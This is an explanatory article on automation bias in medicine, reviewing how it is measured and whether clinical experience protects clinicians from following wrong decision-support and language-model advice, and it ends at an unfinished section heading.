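# Does clinical expertise protect against automation bias?

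## What is automation bias, and how is it measured in clinicians of different skill?

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of seeking and weighing the evidence oneself, so that the user repeats the machine's errors. In medicine the machine is usually a decision support system, software that offers a clinician a diagnosis, score, alert or recommendation but leaves the decision to the clinician. Such software reads electrocardiograms (tracings of the heart's electrical activity), marks suspicious areas on mammograms and warns of dangerous drug combinations. Newer systems also answer diagnostic questions in prose. Clinicians often do better with this software, but every system is sometimes wrong, and the patient then depends on the clinician to notice the error.

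Skilled clinicians seem likely to notice the machine's errors more often. A cardiologist who can read the tracing herself can check the printed interpretation against her own reading, while a student is much less able to do so. On this view, expertise reduces over-reliance on the machine. The rival view is that expertise mostly changes when clinicians over-rely on it. Experienced clinicians may reject a bad suggestion on a routine case but still follow one on a hard case, or overlook what the software failed to flag. They may also avoid bad advice only because they reject a lot of advice, including sound advice. Choosing between these views requires separating what a clinician knew beforehand from how the machine changed the answer, and many published figures mix the two.

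The idea of automation bias came from aviation, where Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied how people work with automated cockpit aids. Goddard's 2012 doctoral thesis, *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support*, was built around a systematic review and found that the most explicit work on automation bias was still in aviation.

### Errors of omission and commission

Mosier and Skitka described automation bias as the use of automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", and distinguished two kinds of error it causes. A clinician makes an omission error when they miss a problem because the system did not flag it, and a commission error when they act on the system's wrong advice.

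In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) deliberately induced omission errors. They asked 120 students in the last two years of medical school to prescribe for nine invented patients on a simulated hospital system. Each patient's list contained one medicine that was plainly dangerous for that patient. The students missed it in 49.1% of scenarios without alert software and in 77.8% when the software was running but gave no alert about the drug. This happened even though the instructions had warned them that alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always check the built-in drug reference.

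Clinicians can make commission errors when they rely on the computer readings that electrocardiogram machines print. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study in which clinicians accepted a false computer reading of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in a quarter of cases. Some patients then received heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners they did not need.

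Two broader terms describe how well a decision fits the quality of the advice. Over-reliance is accepting incorrect advice, and under-reliance is rejecting correct advice. The students in Lyell and colleagues' study showed both. When the software falsely warned against a safe medicine, they withheld the medicine in 64.3% of scenarios, compared with 7.4% when no software was running. When the software correctly warned against a dangerous drug, they prescribed it anyway in 8.3% of scenarios.

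Automation bias and over-reliance differ slightly, though much of the literature uses the terms interchangeably. Automation bias means reaching a decision by letting the machine's output replace checking, while over-reliance is only the visible result. Lyell and colleagues point to human factors research in which some people looked at all the information they needed to expose the error and still accepted the wrong advice, which those researchers call "looking but not seeing". Almost every experiment on clinicians records the result and infers the process, so the inference deserves some caution.

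### What studies mean by an expert

The word "expertise" is at least as problematic, because researchers use it for several properties of a clinician, and a doctor may have one without the others.

Years in practice are the easiest measure of expertise to collect. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked the pathologists in their experiment to place themselves in one of four bands, from under five years to over fifteen. Other studies compare clinicians by speciality or by professional grade, such as students, residents and consultants. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a scoping review of 45 studies, found that researchers typically distinguish experts from non-experts by years or level of training. Seniority, meaning years or grade, is thus the usual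 stand-in for expertise, but it is imprecise, since a dermatologist with thirty years in practice is senior and may still be poor at reading chest X-rays.

Task skill is a clinician's ability at the particular judgement under study. To measure it, researchers have to test clinicians on the same kind of case without the system's help. The share they get right is their baseline accuracy. Task skill is the property most obviously connected to catching a machine's mistake, since someone who cannot tell a malignant lesion from a benign one has no independent grounds for objecting when the software mislabels it.

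Self-confidence is a belief about one's own skill, and it can be mistaken. Rosbach and colleagues measured it separately from experience by asking for a rating from one to five after each estimate. This separation helps in choosing between the two hypotheses. Suppose that doctors with twenty years' experience follow wrong advice less often than residents do. They may recognise the errors, or they may simply trust themselves over any adviser, in which case they will reject good advice at a similar rate. A study that records only years in practice cannot distinguish these explanations. Goddard adds familiarity with the software, which a newly qualified doctor may have more of than a professor.

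### The accuracy gap

The simplest measure needs only one answer per case. Researchers show clinicians a set of cases with advice, some of it right and some wrong, and subtract:

accuracy gap = accuracy when the advice is right − accuracy when the advice is wrong

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a narrative review, reports results from a much-cited mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of images correctly when given correct suggestions and 19.8% when given wrong ones, a gap of about 60 percentage points. The most experienced rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly, a gap of about 37 points.

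Measuring the harm done by wrong advice requires knowing how clinicians would have done alone. The gap doesn't show this, because both of its accuracy figures come from clinicians who had seen a suggestion. In an invented example, a doctor is right on 90% of the cases where the system is right and on 50% of those where it is wrong, so her gap is 40 points. Alone, she would have scored 80% on the first group and 60% on the second, because cases the software gets wrong tend to be hard for people too. Of the 40 points, 10 are help from good advice, 20 are the difference in difficulty between the two groups of cases, and only 10 are harm from wrong advice.

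Researchers can remove much of the problem of unequal case difficulty by writing the advice themselves and choosing which cases get a wrong suggestion. Participants believe that an AI system produced this simulated advice. However, invented errors may not resemble those that real software makes, which is why Rosbach and colleagues used a working model. Even with perfectly matched cases, the gap in accuracy between cases with right and wrong advice combines the benefit of one with the harm of the other, so a clinician who gains a lot from right advice can look more gullible than she is.

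### The rate of harmful reversals

A better way to isolate the machine's influence is to ask twice. The clinician answers alone, then sees the advice, then answers again. A harmful reversal is a correct unaided judgement that the clinician changes to a wrong one after wrong advice. The medical literature also calls it a negative consultation, and Goddard regards it as the clearest measure of automation bias. When the first answer and the advice differ in correctness, four things can happen:

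| First answer | Advice | Final answer | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Right | The clinician resisted bad advice |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Harmful reversal |
| Wrong | Right | Right | The clinician used good advice |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance |

If the first answer and the advice agree, researchers can infer nothing about reliance, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out. A doctor who suspected pneumonia, read "pneumonia" on the screen and wrote down pneumonia may have studied the advice or ignored it. An older way of scoring overlooks this and treats every wrong final answer after wrong advice as over-reliance, including the answers of people who were wrong from the start. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on how people use AI advice and found this scoring in ten of them. (Only two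 of the 22 recruited people who knew the field or the AI; the rest used novices, so the finer points of measurement in this area rest mostly on lay volunteers.)

Researchers divide the number of harmful reversals by different totals. Rosbach and colleagues use all the judgements that people made with AI help. In their experiment, 28 trained pathology experts estimated what percentage of the cells in each of 20 tissue images were tumour cells, first alone and then, two weeks later, with the model's estimate on display. An answer counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for a type of DNA sequencing. Harmful reversals made up about 7% of the aided estimates. A hospital can use that figure to judge roughly how often to expect harmful reversals with this model and these images. The figure does not measure how persuadable the pathologists were, because the total includes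 cases in which the model was right or the pathologist was already wrong, and a harmful reversal could not occur in those cases.

The other denominator is the number of real opportunities: cases in which the first answer was right and the advice wrong. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) sets out a measure of this type, relative self-reliance, which is the share of those opportunities in which the person stays with the right answer. Subtract it from one and the result is the rate of harmful reversals per opportunity:

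harmful reversal rate = harmful reversals ÷ cases with a right first answer and wrong advice

This measure bears most directly on whether skill protects against automation bias, but it can also reflect people's inconsistency. A pathologist who estimates 27% one day and 23% two weeks later has crossed the 25% threshold, with or without a machine. Rosbach and colleagues had no second unaided round to measure how often this happens, so some of their 7% may be ordinary variation.

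Asking clinicians for an answer both before and after they see the advice may also change the behaviour under study. Automation bias means letting the machine replace one's own search, and requiring an unaided answer first ensures that clinicians do some searching. Raees and Papangelis list "cognitive forcing", which covers designs that push people to think before they accept advice, among the interventions that improve reliance. If a forced first answer works in the same way, two-step experiments will understate automation bias on a ward where the alert or printed reading arrives together with the case. Researchers can instead include scenarios with no support, as Lyell and colleagues did. This preserves the natural order of events but yields only averages, so researchers cannot identify the individual answers that the software overturned.

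### Weight of advice

Some clinical judgements are numbers, such as a dose, a risk or a percentage of tumour cells, and there a clinician can move part of the way. Weight of advice is the share of the distance from one's first estimate to the advice that one moves after seeing it:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Say a pathologist first estimates 20% tumour cells, the model gives 60%, and she settles on 40%. She has moved 20 points out of a possible 40, so the weight she gave the advice is 20 ÷ 40 = 0.5. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it fully. Rosbach and colleagues cite research on advice in general, in which people typically moved about 30% of the way toward the advice. They also cite a 2022 study of general practitioners judging cancer risk with an AI system, in which the average weight was about 0.54.

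The formula doesn't include the true value, so it can't show whether taking the advice improved the estimate. The pathologist's weight in the example is 0.5 whether the real figure is 58%, in which case her revision was an improvement, or 22%, in which case the model's advice moved her from a nearly perfect answer to a bad one. For the same reason, a low average among experts is ambiguous. They may have discounted a system that was less accurate than they were, which is sensible, or one that was more accurate. Averages also hide differences between individuals. If half of a group copies the machine and half ignores it, the average weight is 0.5 even though nobody compromised.

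There are arithmetical nuisances too. When the first estimate equals the advice the denominator is zero and the weight has no value. If the two are merely close, tiny movements produce large numbers: from 58% to 62% after advice of 60% gives a weight of 2. Moving away from the advice gives a negative number. Many researchers clip everything to the range from zero to one, which can disguise how strong the pull really was. Rosbach and colleagues use a version built from absolute distances that stays within the range by construction:

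normalised weight = |final − first| ÷ (|final − advice| + |final − first|)

The normalised weight no longer shows whether a clinician moved towards the advice or away from it, so it can't distinguish mild trust from distrust. If the pathologist who started at 20% against advice of 60% drops to 10%, her normalised weight is 10 ÷ 60, or about 0.17. She would get the same value if she moved towards the advice, to just under 27%.

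### A trainee and a specialist

An invented example shows why the choice of measure matters when clinicians differ in skill. Suppose a system gives wrong advice on 20 of 100 cases. Working alone, a trainee gets 10 of those 20 cases right and a specialist gets 17 right. With the system switched on, each gives up 4 correct answers because of its advice, and neither corrects any wrong answers.

| On the 20 wrong-advice cases | Trainee | Specialist |
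|---|---|---|
| Right without the system | 10 (50%) | 17 (85%) |
| Correct answers lost | 4 | 4 |
| Right with the system | 6 (30%) | 13 (65%) |
| Fall in accuracy | 20 points | 20 points |
| Harmful reversals as a share of all 100 cases | 4% | 4% |
| Harmful reversals per opportunity | 4 of 10 (40%) | 4 of 17 (24%) |

Without an unaided baseline, a researcher can mistake specialists' greater knowledge for strong protection against bad advice. In this example, the specialist is right on 65% of the wrong-advice cases and the trainee on 30%, but the same 35-point gap existed before the system was switched on, when they were right on 85% and 50%.

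Using the baseline, a second researcher counts reversals, or compares the fall in accuracy, and reports that the two are equally vulnerable. A third divides reversals by opportunities and reports that, when given wrong advice, the trainee abandoned 40% of her correct answers and the specialist 24%. Both reports are correct, but they measure different things. The harm to patients is identical, at 4 extra wrong answers in 100 cases. The third researcher's figure better describes the clinician, because the specialist kept 13 of the 17 correct answers that wrong advice could have changed, while the trainee kept 6 of 10. However, such small denominators make the rates unstable, and one more reversal each would raise them to 50% for the trainee and 29% for the specialist.

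A first-year student in the trainee's place might be right on only 2 of the 20 cases, then follow the machine's advice on every case and lose both correct answers. The student would have 2 harmful reversals and a 10-point fall in accuracy, compared with the specialist's 4 reversals and 20-point fall. By either measure the student looks half as vulnerable as the specialist, despite never resisting the advice. This is a floor effect, in which people seem unharmed because they had few correct answers to lose. It can make expertise look like a liability, and it is the first thing to rule out when a study reports that wrong advice hurt the experts most. The rate of harmful reversals per opportunity captures the student's vulnerability better, at 100%, but a rate based on two cases is almost useless, and it is undefined for someone with no correct first answers.

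In the prescribing experiment of Lyell and colleagues, the software's missed alerts and false alarms were almost equally harmful when measured as a share of the largest possible increase in errors. Unaided, the students missed 49.1% of the dangerous drugs, so missed alerts could raise these omission errors by at most 50.9 percentage points. The actual increase was 28.7 points, or about 56% of that maximum. The students wrongly withheld a safe drug in only 7.4% of unaided scenarios, so false alarms could raise these commission errors by up to 92.6 points. The actual increase was 56.9 points, or about 61% of the maximum. By this measure, false alarms caused about twice the raw increase mostly because the students already missed so many dangerous drugs without the software.

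### The early pooled figures

In early medical research, harmful reversals occurred in roughly 6 to 11% of cases, and wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. These figures are still cited. They come from the systematic review in Goddard's thesis, which narrowed 13,821 papers to 74 studies, and they describe software that predates current AI.

The range of 6 to 11% comes from four studies, published between 1999 and 2006, with rates of 6%, 7%, 8% and 11%. All four used text-based aids that clinicians consulted when they chose to, and the study with the highest rate tested electronic reference sources that the physicians picked themselves, rather than a system that issues a diagnosis. The rates are percentages of all cases, so they depend heavily on how often the aid was wrong, which Goddard notes very few of the healthcare studies reported. The same studies also recorded benefits.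 In the one with the 6% rate, clinicians changed a wrong diagnosis to a right one in 12% of cases. In another, correct answers rose from 29% to 50% even though 7% of cases changed from right to wrong. Rosbach and colleagues' 2026 study of pathologists using a modern image-recognition model also found a rate of 7%, but the tasks and the aids' error rates differed so much from those in the older studies that it is hard to say how much the similarity means.

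The 26% figure is credited to different sources. Rosbach and colleagues cite a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera, while other papers cite Goddard. The calculation is Goddard's, as it already appears in full in the 2012 thesis. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt published the systematic review as a journal article, *Automation bias*, which is cited as either 2011, when it appeared online, or 2012, when it appeared in an issue.

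Goddard pooled four experiments that compared clinicians who received wrong computer advice with clinicians who judged the same kind of material without it. Three concerned electrocardiograms, and the fourth tested whether nurses could spot errors in computer-generated orders for children's drug infusions. Clinicians with wrong advice made the corresponding error in 231 of 427 decisions (54%), and those without advice made it in 172 of 407 (42%). The pooled risk ratio was 1.26 (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 1.44). The 26% is a relative increase, equivalent to about 12 percentage points, not the rate at which clinicians followed wrong advice. In the oldest of the four, an electrocardiogram study from 1995, clinicians with a misleading report were wrong in 55 of 63 decisions (87%), but those with no report were also wrong in 40 of 57 (70%).

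Neither figure separates novices from experts. Goddard described the role of experience in prose, drawing on eight papers that disagreed. Inexperienced users were more often misled by the software but also gained the most from it overall, and at least one study found the bias among experienced users as well.

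## Do experienced clinicians resist wrong advice when reading scans and tracings?

Experienced clinicians usually follow wrong advice on medical images less often than novices do, but they still follow a lot of it. It is harder to say how much their experience protects them, because the best-known experiment never tested its radiologists without advice, and most experiments that included such a test were small or used only a few wrong suggestions.

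### The Cologne mammography experiment

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with the help of what they believed was an AI system. The radiologists gave each mammogram a BI-RADS category, a standard score that runs from normal to highly suspicious for cancer and guides follow-up. The researchers actually supplied the suggested categories. The first ten were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

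Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment* gives the size of each group and how long its members had been reading mammograms.

| Group | Radiologists | Average time reading mammograms | Correct after right advice | Correct after wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% |
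| Very experienced | 5 | 10.8 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the advice was correct, radiologists scored almost the same regardless of experience, so a hospital that looked only at those cases could not have distinguished a radiologist new to mammography from one with a decade of experience. When the advice was wrong, the inexperienced radiologists categorised two or three of the 12 mammograms correctly on average, and the very experienced ones five or six.

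Most of that difference lies between the middle group and the top one. The three groups averaged 2.8, 5.4 and 15.2 years of experience, according to *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* (2023), an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie. The middle group had spent only about one of those 5.4 years on mammograms, and did just 5 points better than the beginners. The top group's advantage may have had more to do with mammography experience than with years as a doctor.

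Inexperienced radiologists were also especially likely to accept a suggested category that was too high, an error that can send a healthy woman for unnecessary tests. On the researchers' measure of bias for these suggestions, the inexperienced group averaged 4.0, the middle group 2.4 and the very experienced group 1.2. This result is not evidence that experience protected the radiologists equally well against a category that was too low, which can leave a cancer untreated.

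The inexperienced radiologists gave their own skill a median rating of 2 out of 10 and the system's accuracy a median rating of 9 out of 10, although the system had been wrong on 12 of the 50 mammograms. Dratsch and colleagues suggest that low confidence may have made this group more vulnerable. In the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), lead author Dratsch said that his team had expected wrong suggestions to influence less experienced readers in particular, and was surprised to see such an effect on highly experienced ones.

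The very experienced group had only five radiologists, so one unusual reader could have moved its average considerably. A more serious limitation, which the researchers acknowledge, is that nobody read the mammograms without advice. The very experienced group's 26-point lead over the beginners when the advice was wrong could therefore come from greater skill at mammography, better resistance to the advice, or both.

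### Comparing advice with unaided reading

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery wall) on 20 scans of the brain's arteries. They judged each scan both with and without AI marks, a comparison the Cologne experiment lacks. Some of the marks were false alarms on harmless variations, such as an artery that divides and rejoins.

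The table shows how often each group rated the false-alarm scans as unremarkable, the lowest level of suspicion.

| Group | Without AI | With a false alarm | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19 of 30 (63.3%) | 7 of 30 (23.3%) | −40.0 points |
| Moderately experienced | 18 of 30 (60.0%) | 14 of 30 (46.7%) | −13.3 points |
| Very experienced | 19 of 30 (63.3%) | 19 of 30 (63.3%) | none |

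The groups were almost equally accurate without AI, so a difference in baseline accuracy cannot explain the large gap between them with AI. This is the clearest evidence that experience can protect a reader against a false alarm. However, each row is based on only 30 readings, and a total can stay the same when individual readings change in opposite directions.

Experience gave much weaker protection in a mammography experiment at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that six breast radiologists, two at each of three levels of experience, read 200 mammograms. The researchers used a real system's output but secretly shifted 30% of its recommendations by one category, so that the errors were plausible. In half of the altered cases, the radiologists saw the advice before making their own decision. The least experienced pair followed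 the wrong advice in 41.7% of these cases and the most experienced pair in 30.0%. Each pair made 60 of these readings, so the difference was only seven readings (25 versus 18).

In the other half, the radiologists gave their own answer before they saw the advice. The least experienced pair then changed a correct answer to a wrong one in 38.3% of cases, and the most experienced pair did so in 28.3%. Overall, the six radiologists followed wrong advice in 36.1% of cases when they saw it first and 33.9% when they saw it second, so answering first seems to have helped only slightly.

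In a later session the system also displayed heat maps, coloured overlays that show which parts of the image most influenced its recommendation. The rate at which radiologists followed advice that came first dropped to 20.0% in the least experienced pair and to roughly one case in six in the most experienced pair, and most of the difference between the two pairs disappeared. Practice may have contributed to the improvement, since this session always came last.

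### A poor system for reading X-rays

Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, used a model's real errors rather than invented ones. The model had done well on its original test images but was correct on only 12 of 21 hospital X-ray examinations of the arm and hand. The researchers collected their data online in 2021, so the results describe a weak model from that period. The participants were 54 student radiographers and 40 qualified ones (radiographers take X-rays, and some also interpret them). Each participant received three examinations. They judged the plain images, then saw a heat map, and finally saw the model's verdict and confidence level.

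On the examinations that the model got wrong, the students' accuracy fell by 9.6 percentage points, from 59.0% to 49.4%, while the qualified radiographers' accuracy fell by 4.3 points, from 68.6% to 64.3%. The students also reported changing their minds after seeing the model's verdict more often than the radiographers did, in 32.7% of cases compared with 19.3%.

The radiographers were less swayed by wrong advice than the students, but they still seem to have benefited from good advice. When the model was right, their accuracy rose by 14.7 points and the students' by 13.0. If the radiographers had been ignoring the model, they would probably have gained much less than the students.

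The difference in the harm from wrong advice is fragile, though, because it is based on only 53 final decisions by students and 39 by radiographers. The radiographers' fall of 4.3 points is fewer than two decisions. The published percentages are averages across examinations. Pooling the decisions instead gives a fall of about 6 points for students and 4 for radiographers, which more than halves the difference between them.

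The comparison is also not fully equivalent, because participants gave their unaided answers one image at a time but their final answers after seeing every view in the examination. Extra views can reveal a fracture that is invisible in the first one, so some of the change in accuracy may have nothing to do with the AI. Many participants also worked on phones, which are a poor substitute for the monitors hospitals use to read X-rays.

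The result points in the same direction as older research. Rainey and colleagues cite a 2014 prescribing experiment by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, in which experienced users were less likely to change their first decision. They also cite a 2018 study of electrocardiogram reading by Bond and colleagues as evidence that less experienced clinicians switch more often and show more automation bias. These studies tested earlier kinds of decision support, so they are better evidence that the pattern is old than of how large it is with current systems.

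### Why experts can lose more answers and still resist better

The largest of these experiments seems at first to support both hypotheses about expertise. Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, tested 259 medical students and primary care doctors in Sweden between September 2023 and June 2024. Participants looked at 21 photographs of children's eardrums for 30 seconds each and had to decide whether each ear was normal, was acutely infected, or had fluid behind the eardrum without acute infection.

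Immediately afterwards, the participants saw the same photographs in a new order, this time with probability scores from a fictional AI system. The scores favoured the correct diagnosis for 18 photographs and a wrong one for three, making the system 86% accurate. The participants' overall accuracy rose from 64% to 75%, but on the three photographs with wrong advice it fell from 41% to 25%.

Hedman and colleagues found that, on the three photographs with wrong advice, accuracy fell by more percentage points among the most experienced doctors than in any other group. This contradicts their conclusion that these doctors "were not misled by incorrect AI suggestions". They based that conclusion on an automation bias score, and treated a score above 1 as a sign that the system misled people. The score was 1.4 for students, 1.2 for doctors with up to five years' experience, 1.1 for those with six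 to ten years and 0.9 for those with 11 years or more.

The two results make sense once it is clear what the score measures. It is apparently the number of correct first answers that people abandoned after wrong advice, divided by the number that they kept. Across all the participants those numbers were 174 and 148, and 174 ÷ 148 is about 1.2, the overall score in the paper. A score of 1 therefore means that people gave up half of their correct answers, which is hardly a sign of safety. Each group's score can be converted into the rate of harmful reversals per opportunity:

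harmful reversal rate = score ÷ (1 + score)

The last column below uses this formula. Its values are approximate, because the published scores are rounded.

| Experience | Correct unaided | Correct after wrong advice | Fall | Correct answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 35% | 17% | 18 points | 58% |
| Up to 5 years | 40% | 24% | 16 points | 55% |
| 6 to 10 years | 42% | 27% | 15 points | 52% |
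| 11 years or more | 56% | 36% | 20 points | 47% |

Wrong advice reduced accuracy most among the most experienced doctors because they had more correct answers to lose. Beginners had fewer, which created a mild floor effect. The most experienced doctors were about 11 percentage points less likely than students to abandon a correct answer, but they still abandoned nearly half of their correct answers.

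Some of these reversals would have happened without the machine's advice. When the advice agreed with a correct first answer, participants still switched to a wrong answer 9% of the time (284 of 3,132 judgements). This is a rough measure of how inconsistent people were when they saw a photograph twice. Participants abandoned far more of their correct answers (54%) after wrong advice, but the photographs with wrong advice were harder, and people are probably less consistent on hard cases.

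The experienced doctors also made better use of correct advice, whereas general distrust of the system would have led them to reject more of it. Hedman and colleagues' score for rejecting correct advice falls from 1.1 among students to 0.68 in the most experienced group. Converted as before, these scores mean that when the system offered the right diagnosis, students corrected about 48% of their initial mistakes and the most experienced doctors about 60%.

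These comparisons depend on just three photographs. Hedman and colleagues also grouped people by years of clinical work, and a doctor can practice for 11 years without examining many ears. People with more years of clinical work gave more correct answers, but we can't tell from the study whether skill with eardrums or something else about senior doctors protected them.

### Cancers that the software misses

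In most of these experiments, the machine gave clinicians an output they could question, such as a category or a mark on the image. Experience may help less when the machine fails to flag a problem. The best recent evidence is from *Automation bias in action*, in which Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) recorded the eye movements of breast screening readers as they worked.

The ten readers worked for the breast screening programme of Britain's National Health Service. Their median experience was 14 years, and the middle half had between 7 and 25. They first read 60 mammograms without AI. Six weeks later they read the same mammograms with Lunit, a commercial AI system that marks suspicious regions and scores them from 10 to 100. The researchers chose a set with many of the system's errors, including 14 cancers it had missed and 14 cancer-free mammograms it had wrongly marked.

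The system missed 14 cancers. On these, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, or from 10 cancers to five or six. The readers who made these omission errors were qualified, and most were very experienced.

Surprisingly, the readers' median specificity, the share of cancer-free mammograms they correctly cleared, rose from 21% to 39% on mammograms with false marks when they could see those marks. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reproduces one of these cases. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked a region for recall when they worked alone, but only two did so when the system displayed three marks with suspicion scores of 35%, 35% and 10%. The low scores may have reassured them. If so, the readers were not simply dismissing the machine's false alarms, and low scores could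 also have made them miss cancers.

The readers may also have become more reluctant to recall women in the second round for reasons unrelated to AI, which would have lowered sensitivity and raised specificity. Everyone completed the unaided round first, so the order of the rounds could have contributed to both changes. Having half of the readers start with AI would have helped to separate the effect of order from the effect of AI.

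In the eye-tracking data, the readers seemed to search a little less. For cancers that the system had missed, they made 0.44 fixations per second on the image with AI and 0.47 without it, a difference of less than one fixation over a 25-second reading. This seems unlikely to explain the whole fall in sensitivity. Some readers may have looked at the cancer and judged it harmless because the software had not marked it. Lyell and colleagues discuss this "looking but not seeing" in their work on prescribing.

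The readers in Taib and colleagues' study had a median of 14 years' experience, yet their performance fell by 32 percentage points. The conference abstract does not break the results down by experience, and ten readers would be too few for a reliable comparison. The study also included no novices, so it can't show whether the experienced readers' performance fell less than beginners' would have.

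The readers were experienced with mammograms but had little experience of working with AI, which the researchers list as a limitation, according to Hall (2026) in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*. Hall also quotes an editorial by Paola Clauser, a breast radiologist in Vienna, who contrasted the readers' good judgement on false marks with their failure on missed cancers. That contrast fits the hypothesis that expertise changes where over-reliance occurs, but confirming it would require a similar experiment with both novices and experts.

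### How many percentage points does experience save?

The experiments that compared groups give very different answers, partly because they measured different things.

| Images | Measure | Least experienced | Most experienced | Advantage of experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms (Cologne) | Accuracy after wrong advice, no unaided baseline | 19.8% | 45.5% | 25.7 points |
| Brain arteries | Fall in "unremarkable" ratings after a false alarm | 40.0 points | 0 points | 40.0 points |
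| Mammograms (Milan) | Wrong advice followed when it came first | 41.7% | 30.0% | 11.7 points |
| Arm and hand X-rays | Fall in accuracy after wrong advice | 9.6 points | 4.3 points | 5.3 points |
| Eardrums | Fall in accuracy after wrong advice | 18 points | 20 points | −2 points |
| Eardrums | Correct answers abandoned after wrong advice | 58% | 47% | 11 points |

A reasonable estimate is that experienced clinicians resist wrong advice about 10 percentage points more often than less experienced ones. The Milan and eardrum experiments, which both recorded how often wrong advice prevailed, found differences close to this. The estimate is rough because the Milan figures come from only two radiologists per group and the eardrum figures from only three photographs. In both experiments, even the most experienced clinicians gave in to wrong advice in 28% to 47% of their opportunities to resist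 it.

Results from simulated advice are hard to apply to a hospital because the researchers who write the errors also decide how easy they are for an expert to catch. A glaring error would make experience look very protective, because a specialist would spot it at once and a beginner might not. A shift of one category, as in Milan, leaves even a specialist room for doubt. These experiments can't show which kind of error a particular hospital's software will make more often.

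*Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the error rate in the Cologne experiment, 12 wrong suggestions out of 40, far exceeds that of systems in clinical use. The same advantage on wrong-advice cases would therefore prevent fewer errors in practice. When 30% of the advice is wrong, a 26-point advantage prevents about eight errors per 100 mammograms. If a hospital's system were wrong on 2% of cases, it would prevent about one error per 200.

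The advantage may not be the same outside these experiments, however. Frequent errors may put clinicians on their guard, in which case the experiments underestimate how often they would follow wrong advice if it were rare. Radiologists who use a reliable system for months may also come to trust it more than they would after ten correct suggestions in a laboratory. On the other hand, these readings had no consequences for patients, and clinicians may check more carefully when a mistake could leave a woman untreated.

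*Augmentation or erosion?* describes MASAI, a real-world Swedish screening trial of 105,934 women. Reading with AI support detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading by two radiologists. An AI system can therefore increase the number of cancers found even if radiologists sometimes follow its mistakes. But the trial compared entire screening procedures, so its detection rates can't show how experienced and inexperienced radiologists differed when the software was wrong.

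## Does experience protect doctors who take advice from language models?

It is still unclear whether experience protects doctors from the errors of language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. Two recent trials seem to give opposite answers, but neither provides much evidence about experience. In Pakistan, wrong advice from ChatGPT lowered doctors' scores considerably. Two Italian researchers claim that it lowered the scores of doctors with over ten years' experience the most, but the trial was too small to establish this. In a study of skin disease, wrong advice barely changed the accuracy of primary care physicians, but they gave very few correct answers to begin with, so their accuracy could not fall much.

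Most image-reading systems in earlier experiments produced a category or a mark. A language model can add a paragraph of reasons, which gives an expert more to check but may also make a wrong diagnosis more convincing. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the second effect as plausible but reports finding no study that tested it directly.

### Planted errors in ChatGPT's advice

In *Trust or Verify?*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) set out the protocol for a randomised trial they ran in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six patients from written case descriptions. They could use conventional reference sources and could choose whether to consult recommendations from GPT-4o, which was then one of the models behind ChatGPT.

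Half of the doctors had access to ChatGPT's unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. According to the trial's entry on the registry site MedPath, these errors were subtle but clinically significant, and trained doctors should be able to identify them. Three physicians who didn't know which group each doctor belonged to scored the answers on the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

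The preprint of the results, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, reports an average score of 84.9% for doctors given error-free advice and 73.3% for those given flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

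These averages cover all six cases, but only three included wrong advice. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the adjusted difference on the cases with wrong advice was about 28 points. The difference was probably larger still among doctors who read the wrong advice, since only about 70% of the participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research.

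However, as in the Cologne mammography experiment, nobody worked without access to advice, so some of this difference is help that the second group didn't get. Unlike in many of the image experiments, both groups diagnosed the same cases, so differences in difficulty can't explain the result.

The trial also can't show whether the 20-hour course helped, because every participant had taken it. Doctors without the course might have lost more.

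### Did the errors hurt senior doctors more?

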